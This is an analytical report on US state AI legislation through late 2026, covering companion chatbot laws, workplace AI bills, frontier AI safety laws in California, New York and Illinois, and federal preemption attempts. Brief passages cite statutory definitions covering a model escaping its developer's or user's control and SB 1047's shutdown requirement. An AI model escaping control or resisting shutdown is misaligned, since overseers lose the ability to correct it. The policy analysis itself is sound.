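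California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that technology groups had lobbied aggressively on both bills. Companies argued that AB 1064 was so broad that it would take away useful products such as AI tutors. Newsom similarly wrote that the bill could effectively ban companion chatbots for minors. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* explains that lawsuits over chatbots were already in the news and had put pressure on him to sign.

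He also vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act." It would have required employers to notify workers before and after using automated systems in employment decisions and allowed workers to appeal.

In September 2026, Newsom signed 13 bills on children and technology. One of them, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Raine had received tips from ChatGPT before his death. The bill came from the lawmakers who led the two rival bills of the year before. It limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot, requires operators to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and exposes companies to lawsuits if they fail to act. Companies must also assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it, according to ABC News' *California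 governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

SB 1119 is much stricter than SB 243, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported it. OpenAI said the law kept "continued access to useful AI tools," the main thing companies had said AB 1064 would take away.

Another of the 13 laws temporarily bans toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*).

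Newsom finished signing bills on September 30. Unions had asked him to approve nine AI bills and said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

One of the seven, SB 947, is a new version of the No Robo Bosses Act. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the bill bars employers from relying only on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must notify the worker. For example, if software rated a warehouse worker too slow, a manager would have to find support for the rating before the warehouse could fire her for it.

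The final bill was weaker than the original because it no longer included an appeals process, the right to sue an employer to force compliance, or coverage of contractors, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). Other new laws ban workplace surveillance in bathrooms, stop employers from using AI to predict workers' emotions, and give health professionals the final say over patient care.

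The two union bills that Newsom vetoed would have protected health care workers. They were probably SB 903, which would have banned replacing mental health workers with AI, and AB 2575, which would have protected health workers from retaliation for refusing to follow an AI recommendation. Those were the two health care bills on the unions' list that he had left out of his announcement earlier that day.

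California's governor also approved several AI laws on other subjects. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists new rules against deepfake impersonation, a ban on removing digital watermarks, and a rule that lawyers may not hand their core work to AI.

### Which features help a bill pass?

Successful AI bills often cover one kind of product, protect sympathetic victims, cost companies little, face few organized opponents and follow another state's law. Chatbot laws usually have several of these features, so their success alone can't show which one matters most. Bills with only some of the features are more useful for working that out.

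| Bill | Who it covers | Main requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149, 2025 | Many organizations that make or use AI | No AI for listed harmful purposes | Became law |
| California SB 243, 2025 | Companion chatbot companies | Reminders and a suicide prevention plan | Became law |
| California AB 1064, 2025 | Companion chatbot companies | No chatbots for children if certain harms are foreseeable | Vetoed |
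| California SB 7, 2025 | Employers | Notices and appeals | Vetoed |
| California SB 947, 2026 | Employers | A human check and a notice | Became law |
| California SB 1119, 2026 | Chatbot companies | Time limits, risk assessments and alerts to parents | Became law |

The cost of complying seems to matter more than how many organizations a bill covers. HB 149 applies to far more organizations than AB 1064 would have, but most of them can comply without changing much. AB 1064 covered one kind of product but could have forced companies to stop offering that product to an entire age group. Scope still matters because a broader bill gives more industries a reason to fight it. A broad discrimination law, for example, can draw objections from employers, banks, insurers and landlords.

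This may be why legislators have had more success regulating the same decisions one industry at a time. A broad law would cover a health insurer's use of AI to deny a claim, for example. Several states that never passed a broad law now regulate that use directly, and the sponsor of such a bill has to overcome opposition only from insurers.

Sympathetic victims help a bill, but they weren't enough to get AB 1064 signed. Both 2025 chatbot bills aimed to protect the same children, and Newsom signed only the one that companies could accept more easily. Victims may better explain why chatbot bills fare better than discrimination bills. Adam Raine's mother held his photograph at the signing of the 2026 laws. Job applicants wrongly rejected by software usually don't know it, so they are unlikely to testify at a hearing.

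Strong opposition doesn't always stop a child-safety bill. AB 1709, a 2026 California law, requires social media companies to turn off "addictive" features such as infinite scrolling for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. Meta criticized the restrictions, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation urged a veto because it thought the bill would effectively ban younger teenagers from social media. Governor Newsom signed it a few weeks after Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had designed features to addict children. The settlement probably made Meta's objections less persuasive.

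Organized supporters can matter as much as organized opponents. Newsom signed SB 947 a year after vetoing SB 7, perhaps because of the unions' campaign or because the new bill was weaker. The two health care bills also had union support, and each covered only one industry, but both failed.

The chatbot bills probably benefited from having earlier laws to copy, since most of the 2026 laws built on those from California and New York. But Virginia's bill failed even though Colorado's discrimination law offered a precedent. Colorado legislators were trying to change that law before it took effect, which probably didn't help. Chatbot bills had another advantage in 2026 because President Trump's order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

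In Connecticut, Maroney's broad AI bill failed twice, but in 2026 the governor signed his SB 5, which includes rules for companion chatbots. The new subject may explain why SB 5 passed, although Maroney had also had two more years to negotiate with the House and the governor.

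## What has happened to frontier AI bills so far?

A frontier AI bill puts duties on companies that develop the most capable general AI models, usually to reduce the risk of a catastrophe such as an attack with a biological weapon. California, New York and Illinois had each enacted one by early December 2026. Their laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

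All three laws are much weaker than the first major bill, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. But Illinois requires annual outside audits, a duty that California and New York had both dropped from their bills, so frontier bills haven't steadily weakened over time.

### How many frontier bills have passed?

Most of the bills below appear in at least one of two sources. The *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), from the law firm Steptoe, surveys five states, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares the main proposals. Companion bills count as one proposal.

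| Proposal | Party control | Main duties | Furthest stage or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Democratic trifecta | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, no release of unreasonably risky models | Passed both chambers; vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Democratic trifecta | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Became law in September 2025 |
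| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Democratic trifecta | Safety plan, incident reports, no release of unreasonably risky models (later narrowed) | Became law in December 2025; amended in March 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668, 2025 | Divided | Published safety plan, outside audits, whistleblower protection | Early stage; pending |
| Illinois HB 3506, 2025 | Democratic trifecta | Risk assessments every 90 days, annual audits | Failed |
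| Illinois HB 4705 and SB 3261, 2026 | Democratic trifecta | Public safety and child protection plans, audits | Failed |
| Illinois HB 4799 and SB 3312, 2026 | Democratic trifecta | Published safety framework, incident reports | Failed |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Democratic trifecta | Protection from liability for developers that publish safety plans | Failed |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Democratic trifecta | Published safety framework, incident reports, annual audits | Became law in July 2026 |
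| Massachusetts S 2630, later part of S 3228 | Democratic trifecta | Published safety framework, annual audits, regular outside evaluations | Passed the Senate; in conference |
| Utah HB 286, 2026 | Republican trifecta | Published safety and child protection plans | Failed after the White House opposed it |

Three of these 11 proposals (27%) became law, compared with 12% to 18% in most counts of all AI bills. But small changes in the method change the rate a lot.

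| What to count | Became law | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 proposals | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Only proposals that have passed or failed | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| The same, treating SB 3312 as a draft of SB 315 | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| All 11, plus two broader New York bills | 3 of 13 | 23% |
| States with at least one of the 11 | 3 of 6 | 50% |

Illinois SB 3312, for example, may not really have failed. It had the same title as SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and directed incident reports to the same state agency. SB 315 has a much lower number, so it was probably an older bill, and legislators probably replaced its original text with a new version of SB 3312.

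The two broader New York bills, which both failed, are also hard to classify. One would have required licenses for high-risk advanced AI systems. The other would have made developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries, so an injured person wouldn't have had to prove carelessness.

The list probably leaves out more failures than successes. Steptoe's tracker covers only California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia, and a bill that never gets a hearing in another state attracts little attention. If ten such bills had failed elsewhere, the enactment rate would fall from 27% to 14%, about the same as for other AI bills. If Massachusetts enacted its pending provisions, the rate would instead rise to 36%.

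All three laws came from Democratic trifectas, but so did nine of the 11 proposals. Only one proposal came from a Republican state and one from a divided state, which is too few to tell whether Democratic legislatures are more likely to pass a frontier bill once it is introduced.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's main frontier AI bills. His first, SB 1047, would have regulated a model from before its training began until after its release.

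Before training a large model, a developer would have needed a safety plan, protection against theft, and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a weapon, and take reasonable steps to prevent that. The developer couldn't have released the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

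Wiener's second bill, SB 53, mostly requires developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk, without setting a standard their precautions must meet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describe the main differences between the two bills.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
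|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training costs, plus some modified versions | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before training | Safety plan, security and shutdown ability | No duties specific to this stage |
| Before release | Risk assessment and safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | A public report, including a summary of any risk assessments by a large developer |
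| Shutdown | Full shutdown ability | None |
| Liability | Penalties if a model caused death, injury or property damage, and possible damages | Penalties for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules |
| Audits | Every year, by an outside auditor | Optional, but large developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt |
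| Whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Computing companies | Must check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duties |

An operation here is one arithmetic step in training, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros. CSIS found public estimates above that level for only three models as of May 2026. The true number is probably higher, since developers often don't publish how much computing they used.

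The difference in coverage matters most for a mid-sized company. Suppose a developer earns $400 million a year and spends $150 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 1047, it would have had to meet all of the bill's requirements, including being able to shut the model down and undergoing audits. Under SB 53, it has to publish a short report of basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

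The penalties differ even more for a large company. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. A fine that small may not change what a company does, although bad publicity or a lawsuit from the attorney general might.

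SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers only the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

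### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Most of the AI companies that SB 1047 would have covered had major reservations about it, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. One concern was open models, which anyone can download. A developer can turn off a model on its own servers but can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also sent objections, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Several prominent AI researchers supported the bill, while some other observers thought it was too weak.

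Both chambers passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He wrote in his veto message that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and that it wasn't based on enough evidence about how AI was developing.

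The first reason can't fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Both bills cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of SB 53's duties apply only to an even smaller group of companies. If Newsom's main concern had been dangerous small models, he would have had more reason to veto SB 53. His objections to strict standards and weak evidence fit the two decisions better. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from a trade association that opposed parts of SB 53, similarly attributes the veto to SB 1047 being too broad and poorly matched to actual risks.

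Wiener said the veto left powerful developers to regulate themselves. Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and asked a group of experts to recommend an approach.

### The expert report

The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report in June 2025.

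The report recommended that legislators focus on "marginal risk," the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools. For example, a search engine can lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens. A frontier model adds risk if it can also guide an untrained person through making one of those pathogens.

The experts especially emphasized transparency because developers know much more about their models than anyone else. They compared this to the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. They also favored incident reporting, whistleblower protections, evaluations by outside experts, and definitions that the state could update as the technology changed.

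Wiener based SB 53 on the report, but the final law doesn't follow all of it. The law makes outside evaluation optional, and the state's technology department can only suggest new definitions to the legislature.

### How SB 53 passed

SB 53 began as a smaller bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version in May 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Wiener added most of the frontier rules in July, so the Senate's 37–0 vote isn't evidence of support for them.

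Legislators then weakened the new rules to reduce opposition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) lists the changes, including these:

- They removed mandatory outside audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
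- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They removed the attorney general's power to change which companies the law covers.
- They stopped protecting contractors who report problems.
- They let companies keep risk assessments of models used only inside the company out of public reports. The state receives confidential summaries instead.
- They barred cities and counties from passing their own frontier rules.

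The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. Anthropic supported it too. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another technology group, opposed it. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators made further changes. The committee warned that some of these positions might be out of date because the groups had less than a week to read the new text.

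The bill then moved quickly. The committee approved the September 5 version on September 11, and the Assembly passed it 59–7 the next day. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. That was eight fewer yes votes than in May, but still above the 21 needed. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

### How New York's law came to resemble California's

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 did, but was milder than SB 1047. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm but, unlike SB 1047, didn't require them to have a way to shut the model down.

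Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the act on December 19 after legislators agreed to amend it, according to IAPP. She signed the resulting chapter amendment on March 27, 2026.

| Subject | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those spending over $100 million on computing | Those with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations |
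| Risky models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Required | Optional, but developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the penalty in the amended law. Legislators removed whistleblower protections from an early draft, and the amendment didn't restore them. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity because these protections cost companies little and can give the state early warning of a problem.

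The amendment broadened a few parts of the law. It added developers losing control of a model to the risks the law covers, and it lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. Both changes matched California's law.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that the audit requirement disappeared from New York's RAISE Act after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. But the talks were private, so it's unclear whether companies persuaded Governor Kathy Hochul to drop it or she already preferred California's approach. California's SB 53 had become law less than three months earlier, and copying it let her say that large developers would face similar rules in both states.

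The final law has critics on both sides. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* objects that it doesn't require independent assessments and sends incident reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which lacks the expertise to use them. The American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* lists RAISE among the worst state AI policies and favors a national framework.

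a16z makes a constitutional argument against some state AI proposals. Courts have interpreted the Constitution to bar states from placing an undue burden on trade with other states, even where Congress hasn't passed a law. A rule about how a company trains its models could be more vulnerable to this argument than a rule about local use, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. The firm acknowledges that a recent Supreme Court decision narrowed the doctrine.

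### Illinois adds outside audits

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which goes further than either state's law. Like those laws, it requires a published safety framework, a report before the release of a new model, and incident reports. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must file a disclosure statement with the state emergency agency and pay a fee before they develop or release a frontier model.

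Summaries of the law differ on how quickly developers must report an incident. Steptoe gives 72 hours, while CSIS gives 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an immediate threat to someone's life.

The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own plan. If a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the auditor can find out whether it ran the tests. This makes the company's promises more reliable, but the audit doesn't require a strong plan, so a company could pass by following a weak one.

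OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. Secure AI Project also supported it, and its policy director, Scott Wisor, told WIRED that without such a law, AI companies "grade their own homework" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). CCIA, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards.

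The NYU center calls that argument weak. The delay until 2028 partly addresses it by giving auditors time to develop their methods. But good auditors may still not exist by then, and only a few developers are large enough to need one. Auditors who depend on a handful of clients may be reluctant to criticize them.

California has also acted to expand this kind of auditing. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which, according to CIO Dive, sets out how independent organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. The Assembly had passed it 67–6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

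A frontier developer could use SB 813's system but probably doesn't have to. Participation was voluntary in the version that a reading group run by AI Among Humans discussed that spring. SB 813 is therefore not in the list of frontier bills above, although organizations approved under it might eventually do audits that other laws require.

### Massachusetts considers testing the models themselves

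The Massachusetts Senate has passed the strictest frontier rules still under consideration. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that outside evaluators would assess a developer's most capable models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. In a summary from a few weeks earlier, Steptoe wrote that developers would issue their own risk reports every 180 days, with an outside evaluation within 30 days of each.

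In Illinois, an auditor checks whether the company tested its model for biological weapons risks as it promised. In Massachusetts, an evaluator would also judge whether the model could help someone make such a weapon, even if the company's plan didn't cover that. The results would be public, but the state couldn't use them to stop a company from developing a model.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI opposes it and wants states to follow Illinois. OpenAI warns that the proposal's evaluations would slow the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared an Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and a Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI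 Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also disagrees with Anthropic about the proposal.

Fowler's comparison is partly fair, because testing a model takes far more work than checking a company's records. But an Illinois auditor uses the company's own standard, rather than one set by the state as in a car inspection.

Massachusetts's proposed frontier AI rules are part of a $575 million economic development bill that senators passed on July 24, 2026, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House version, which passed 148–2 on July 8, has no frontier rules, but this doesn't show that representatives oppose them, because the Senate added them later. A conference committee has had both versions since July 30, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).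 The bill will die if the chambers don't agree by January 5, 2027.

Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, didn't include frontier rules in her original economic proposal. NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026) reports that she called for federal regulation of AI in September. Newsom also wanted federal rules and still signed a state law, so her statement doesn't settle whether she would sign one.

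### A partial success in Connecticut, and the bills that failed

Connecticut enacted only one part of the California model in 2026. Babwah Brennen found that the law protects employees of frontier developers who report problems, but doesn't require risk assessments, incident reports or audits. These protections are among the cheapest parts of a frontier law for companies, which may be why they passed alone. If Connecticut counts, four states have some kind of frontier law.

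Most of the other failures are much harder to explain than SB 1047's. Steptoe lists the other Illinois proposals only as "failed," without saying who opposed them or at what stage they failed. Legislators may have set some of them aside in favor of SB 315, which addresses many of the same issues. That explanation fits HB 4799 and SB 3312 well, and HB 3506, which also required annual audits, reasonably well.

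It doesn't work for SB 3444, which had a different purpose. The bill would have exempted a developer from liability for critical harm caused by its model if the developer had published a safety plan and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. For example, a person injured in a cyberattack carried out by a model might have had no claim against a developer that was merely careless. Legislators who wanted stricter rules had a reason to oppose the bill, but Steptoe doesn't say whether they did.

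Michigan's HB 4668 is still pending, but CSIS says it isn't close to passing. It would cover developers that spend over $100 million a year on computing, and would apply to individual models that cost as little as $5 million. CSIS suspects the bill's author wanted to cover models like DeepSeek's R1, a capable Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train. New York legislators considered a similar rule and dropped it.

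### Did the later bills pass because they required less?

The simplest explanation for the three laws is that legislators dropped the most demanding duties. Newsom vetoed a bill with shutdown rules and large penalties, then a year later signed a bill from the same legislator that had neither. Hochul signed RAISE only after legislators agreed to remove its ban on risky releases. CSIS reaches the same conclusion, noting that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes a shutdown requirement.

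The remaining duties were also easier for companies to accept because leading developers had already published some of the same information voluntarily (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). For those companies, SB 53 mostly turned an existing practice into a legal duty. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so quickly.

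SB 53 imposed weaker duties than SB 1047, but other things also changed between 2024 and 2025. Newsom had the expert report he had asked for, and Anthropic fully supported SB 53 after being more cautious about SB 1047. Because all three changed at once, it's impossible to tell from California's two bills which mattered most.

Illinois is better evidence that conditions had changed. California legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act lost its own after the talks with Hochul. Less than a year after California's change, Illinois enacted an audit requirement in SB 315. The Illinois result also shows that the weakest bill does not always have the best chance. SB 315 passed instead of HB 4799, which had no audits, or the even weaker SB 3444, which offered companies protection from lawsuits.

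OpenAI's position probably helped SB 315 become law in Illinois. The company had opposed SB 1047, but by 2026 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, was telling WIRED that it wanted a series of similar state laws. Large developers already had to follow the California and New York laws, so SB 315 added only a few new duties. A company that expects more state laws also has a reason to support one it finds acceptable, because other states may copy it. OpenAI now uses the Illinois law to argue against the stricter Massachusetts proposal.

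The evidence about AI had also changed. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS writes that this led even the Trump administration, which opposes most state AI laws, to briefly consider requiring government review of such models before release. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 within about three months. The timing suggests that Mythos may have made audits easier to defend, but news accounts of the bill don't show that Mythos changed any votes.

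Weaker requirements probably better explain the 2025 laws, while changes in company positions and evidence better explain the Illinois audits. The two explanations are hard to separate fully because a company's position depends on what a bill requires. For example, OpenAI endorsed an audit of its own promises in Illinois and opposed independent tests of its models in Massachusetts a few weeks later. No state has yet enacted SB 1047's shutdown rule, its duties before training or its penalties based on computing costs, so there is little reason to think the changes since 2024 would be enough to pass them.

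## Do federal threats and campaign money stop state AI bills?

White House pressure probably helped stop one state AI bill, in Utah, and may have helped stop another in Florida. But as of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general ban on state AI laws, and states enacted more than a hundred such laws in the first half of the year. Technology companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Their money probably helped some candidates win seats in California's legislature, but there is little evidence that it has changed a state bill.

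### What the federal government has tried

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put a moratorium, or temporary ban, on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't cancel a state law by itself. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the order required the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome," and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered a problem. States with such laws could also lose federal grants, including money to expand high-speed internet.

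If the task force objected to Illinois's audit requirement for AI developers, Illinois could keep the requirement unless federal lawyers persuaded a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides it.

By mid-June 2026, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, according to ABC News. By late October there was a court fight over the AI law in Colorado, the only state the order names. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls it the test case.

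In March 2026, the White House published a framework that urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with the administration's approach. The most detailed response came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours. Some important Republicans criticized it too.

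In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

| Federal attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
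|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Temporary ban | Rejected by the Senate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Threat of lawsuits and lost grants | An order to agencies, not a statute |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress to override some of them | A recommendation |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Not law |
| Anthropic's bill, leaked in October 2026 | Overrides some of them | A company's proposal, under revision |

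Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass by early January will expire. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). That probably makes a simple ban on state AI laws less likely, but a Democratic Congress could still override state laws as part of a national standard. Smith (2026) considers such a standard possible in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

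### Should there be one national rule?

Supporters of a national rule point out that a strict law in California can change the models people use in Texas, although Texans can't vote for California's legislators. Different laws also create extra work, because after a serious safety incident a developer has to check each state's definition of an incident and its reporting deadline. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would be too onerous for the industry to thrive, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

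They also argue that the United States is competing with China and that state legislators shouldn't make decisions that affect national security. The federal government knows far more than any state about foreign hackers and weapons programs. A national law could also protect people in states that have passed no AI laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would require audits more often than Illinois does.

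Supporters of state authority point out that Congress has discussed AI for years without passing a comprehensive law. If Congress blocked state laws first, companies might face no rules while it kept negotiating. States have long handled consumer protection, and they can correct their mistakes fairly quickly. For example, Colorado narrowed its AI discrimination law before other states had copied it. If Congress had passed the same law, companies in all fifty states would have had to prepare for it.

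EPIC has fought every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Much of the disagreement depends on what Congress would replace the state laws with. Replacing Illinois's law with an equally strict national one is much easier to defend than overriding it without a replacement. The subject of the law matters too. Utah Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, thinks states should lead on AI regulation, but he distinguished between a company developing a model to compete with China and one selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state." The Obernolte–Trahan draft makes a similar distinction by targeting laws on AI development, so frontier AI laws are more exposed to preemption than chatbot laws.

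### Did the order discourage other states?

Babwah Brennen found that fewer states passed AI laws in the first half of 2026, as we would expect if the executive order discouraged legislators. The number of laws fell much less than the number of states passing them.

| | By July 1, 2025 | By July 1, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 | −10% |
| States that enacted at least one | 39 | 29 | −26% |

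The legislative calendar explains part of the drop. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas don't hold regular sessions in even-numbered years. All four were probably among the 39 states in 2025, which would make them four of the ten that dropped out. Several others, including New Mexico and Wyoming, hold only short budget sessions in those years. Some legislators may also have felt less urgency because 46 states had passed an AI law by the end of 2025.

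Party doesn't explain which states passed laws, since Republican trifectas were almost as likely to pass them as Democratic ones. The small gap may exist because three of the four states without a regular session have Republican trifectas. Without those three, the share of Republican trifectas that passed laws rises from 61% to 70%, just above the Democratic share.

If the threat to broadband funding deterred states, those with more money at stake should have been less likely to pass AI laws. States without a new AI law did have more broadband funding on average, $920.9 million compared with $742.2 million for states with one, but a few large states have a big effect on these averages. After California passed an AI law in September, the averages became about $874 million for states without a new law and $780 million for states with one. (Babwah Brennen assigns these two figures to the opposite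 groups, but only this order fits the earlier averages.) Leaving out the four states without a regular session would shrink the gap further, because one of them, Texas, has the largest allocation in the country.

The drop later shrank but probably didn't disappear. Even if all ten states still in session on July 1 without a new law had passed one, the total would have reached only 39, compared with 46 in 2025. NCSL's high count for 2026 isn't evidence against a drop, because its totals for the two years aren't comparable. The NYU center that Babwah Brennen directs usually publishes its full-year count in December, which should allow a better comparison.

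The order didn't stop legislators from proposing AI bills. They introduced more in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News. If the order had an effect, it probably influenced which bills legislative leaders and governors chose to advance. National counts can't show that, because they treat a bill that a leader drops to avoid a federal lawsuit the same as one dropped for lack of time.

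### Did legislators move to the subjects Trump exempted?

The order listed some kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including laws on child safety, data centers and other computing infrastructure. The White House also said it wouldn't target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers.

States passed many more child safety rules in 2026, through new laws on companion chatbots. Babwah Brennen suggests that the order's exemptions may have reduced its chilling effect, but also thinks child safety and data centers would have attracted attention anyway.

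The number of data center laws rose only from 27 to 28, but their content changed more. For 15 years they had mostly offered tax breaks. In 2026, Oklahoma required electric companies to make large customers cover the costs they create, and Idaho limited where data centers could buy water for cooling. Voters' anger over electricity bills and construction probably explains this change better than a presidential exemption does.

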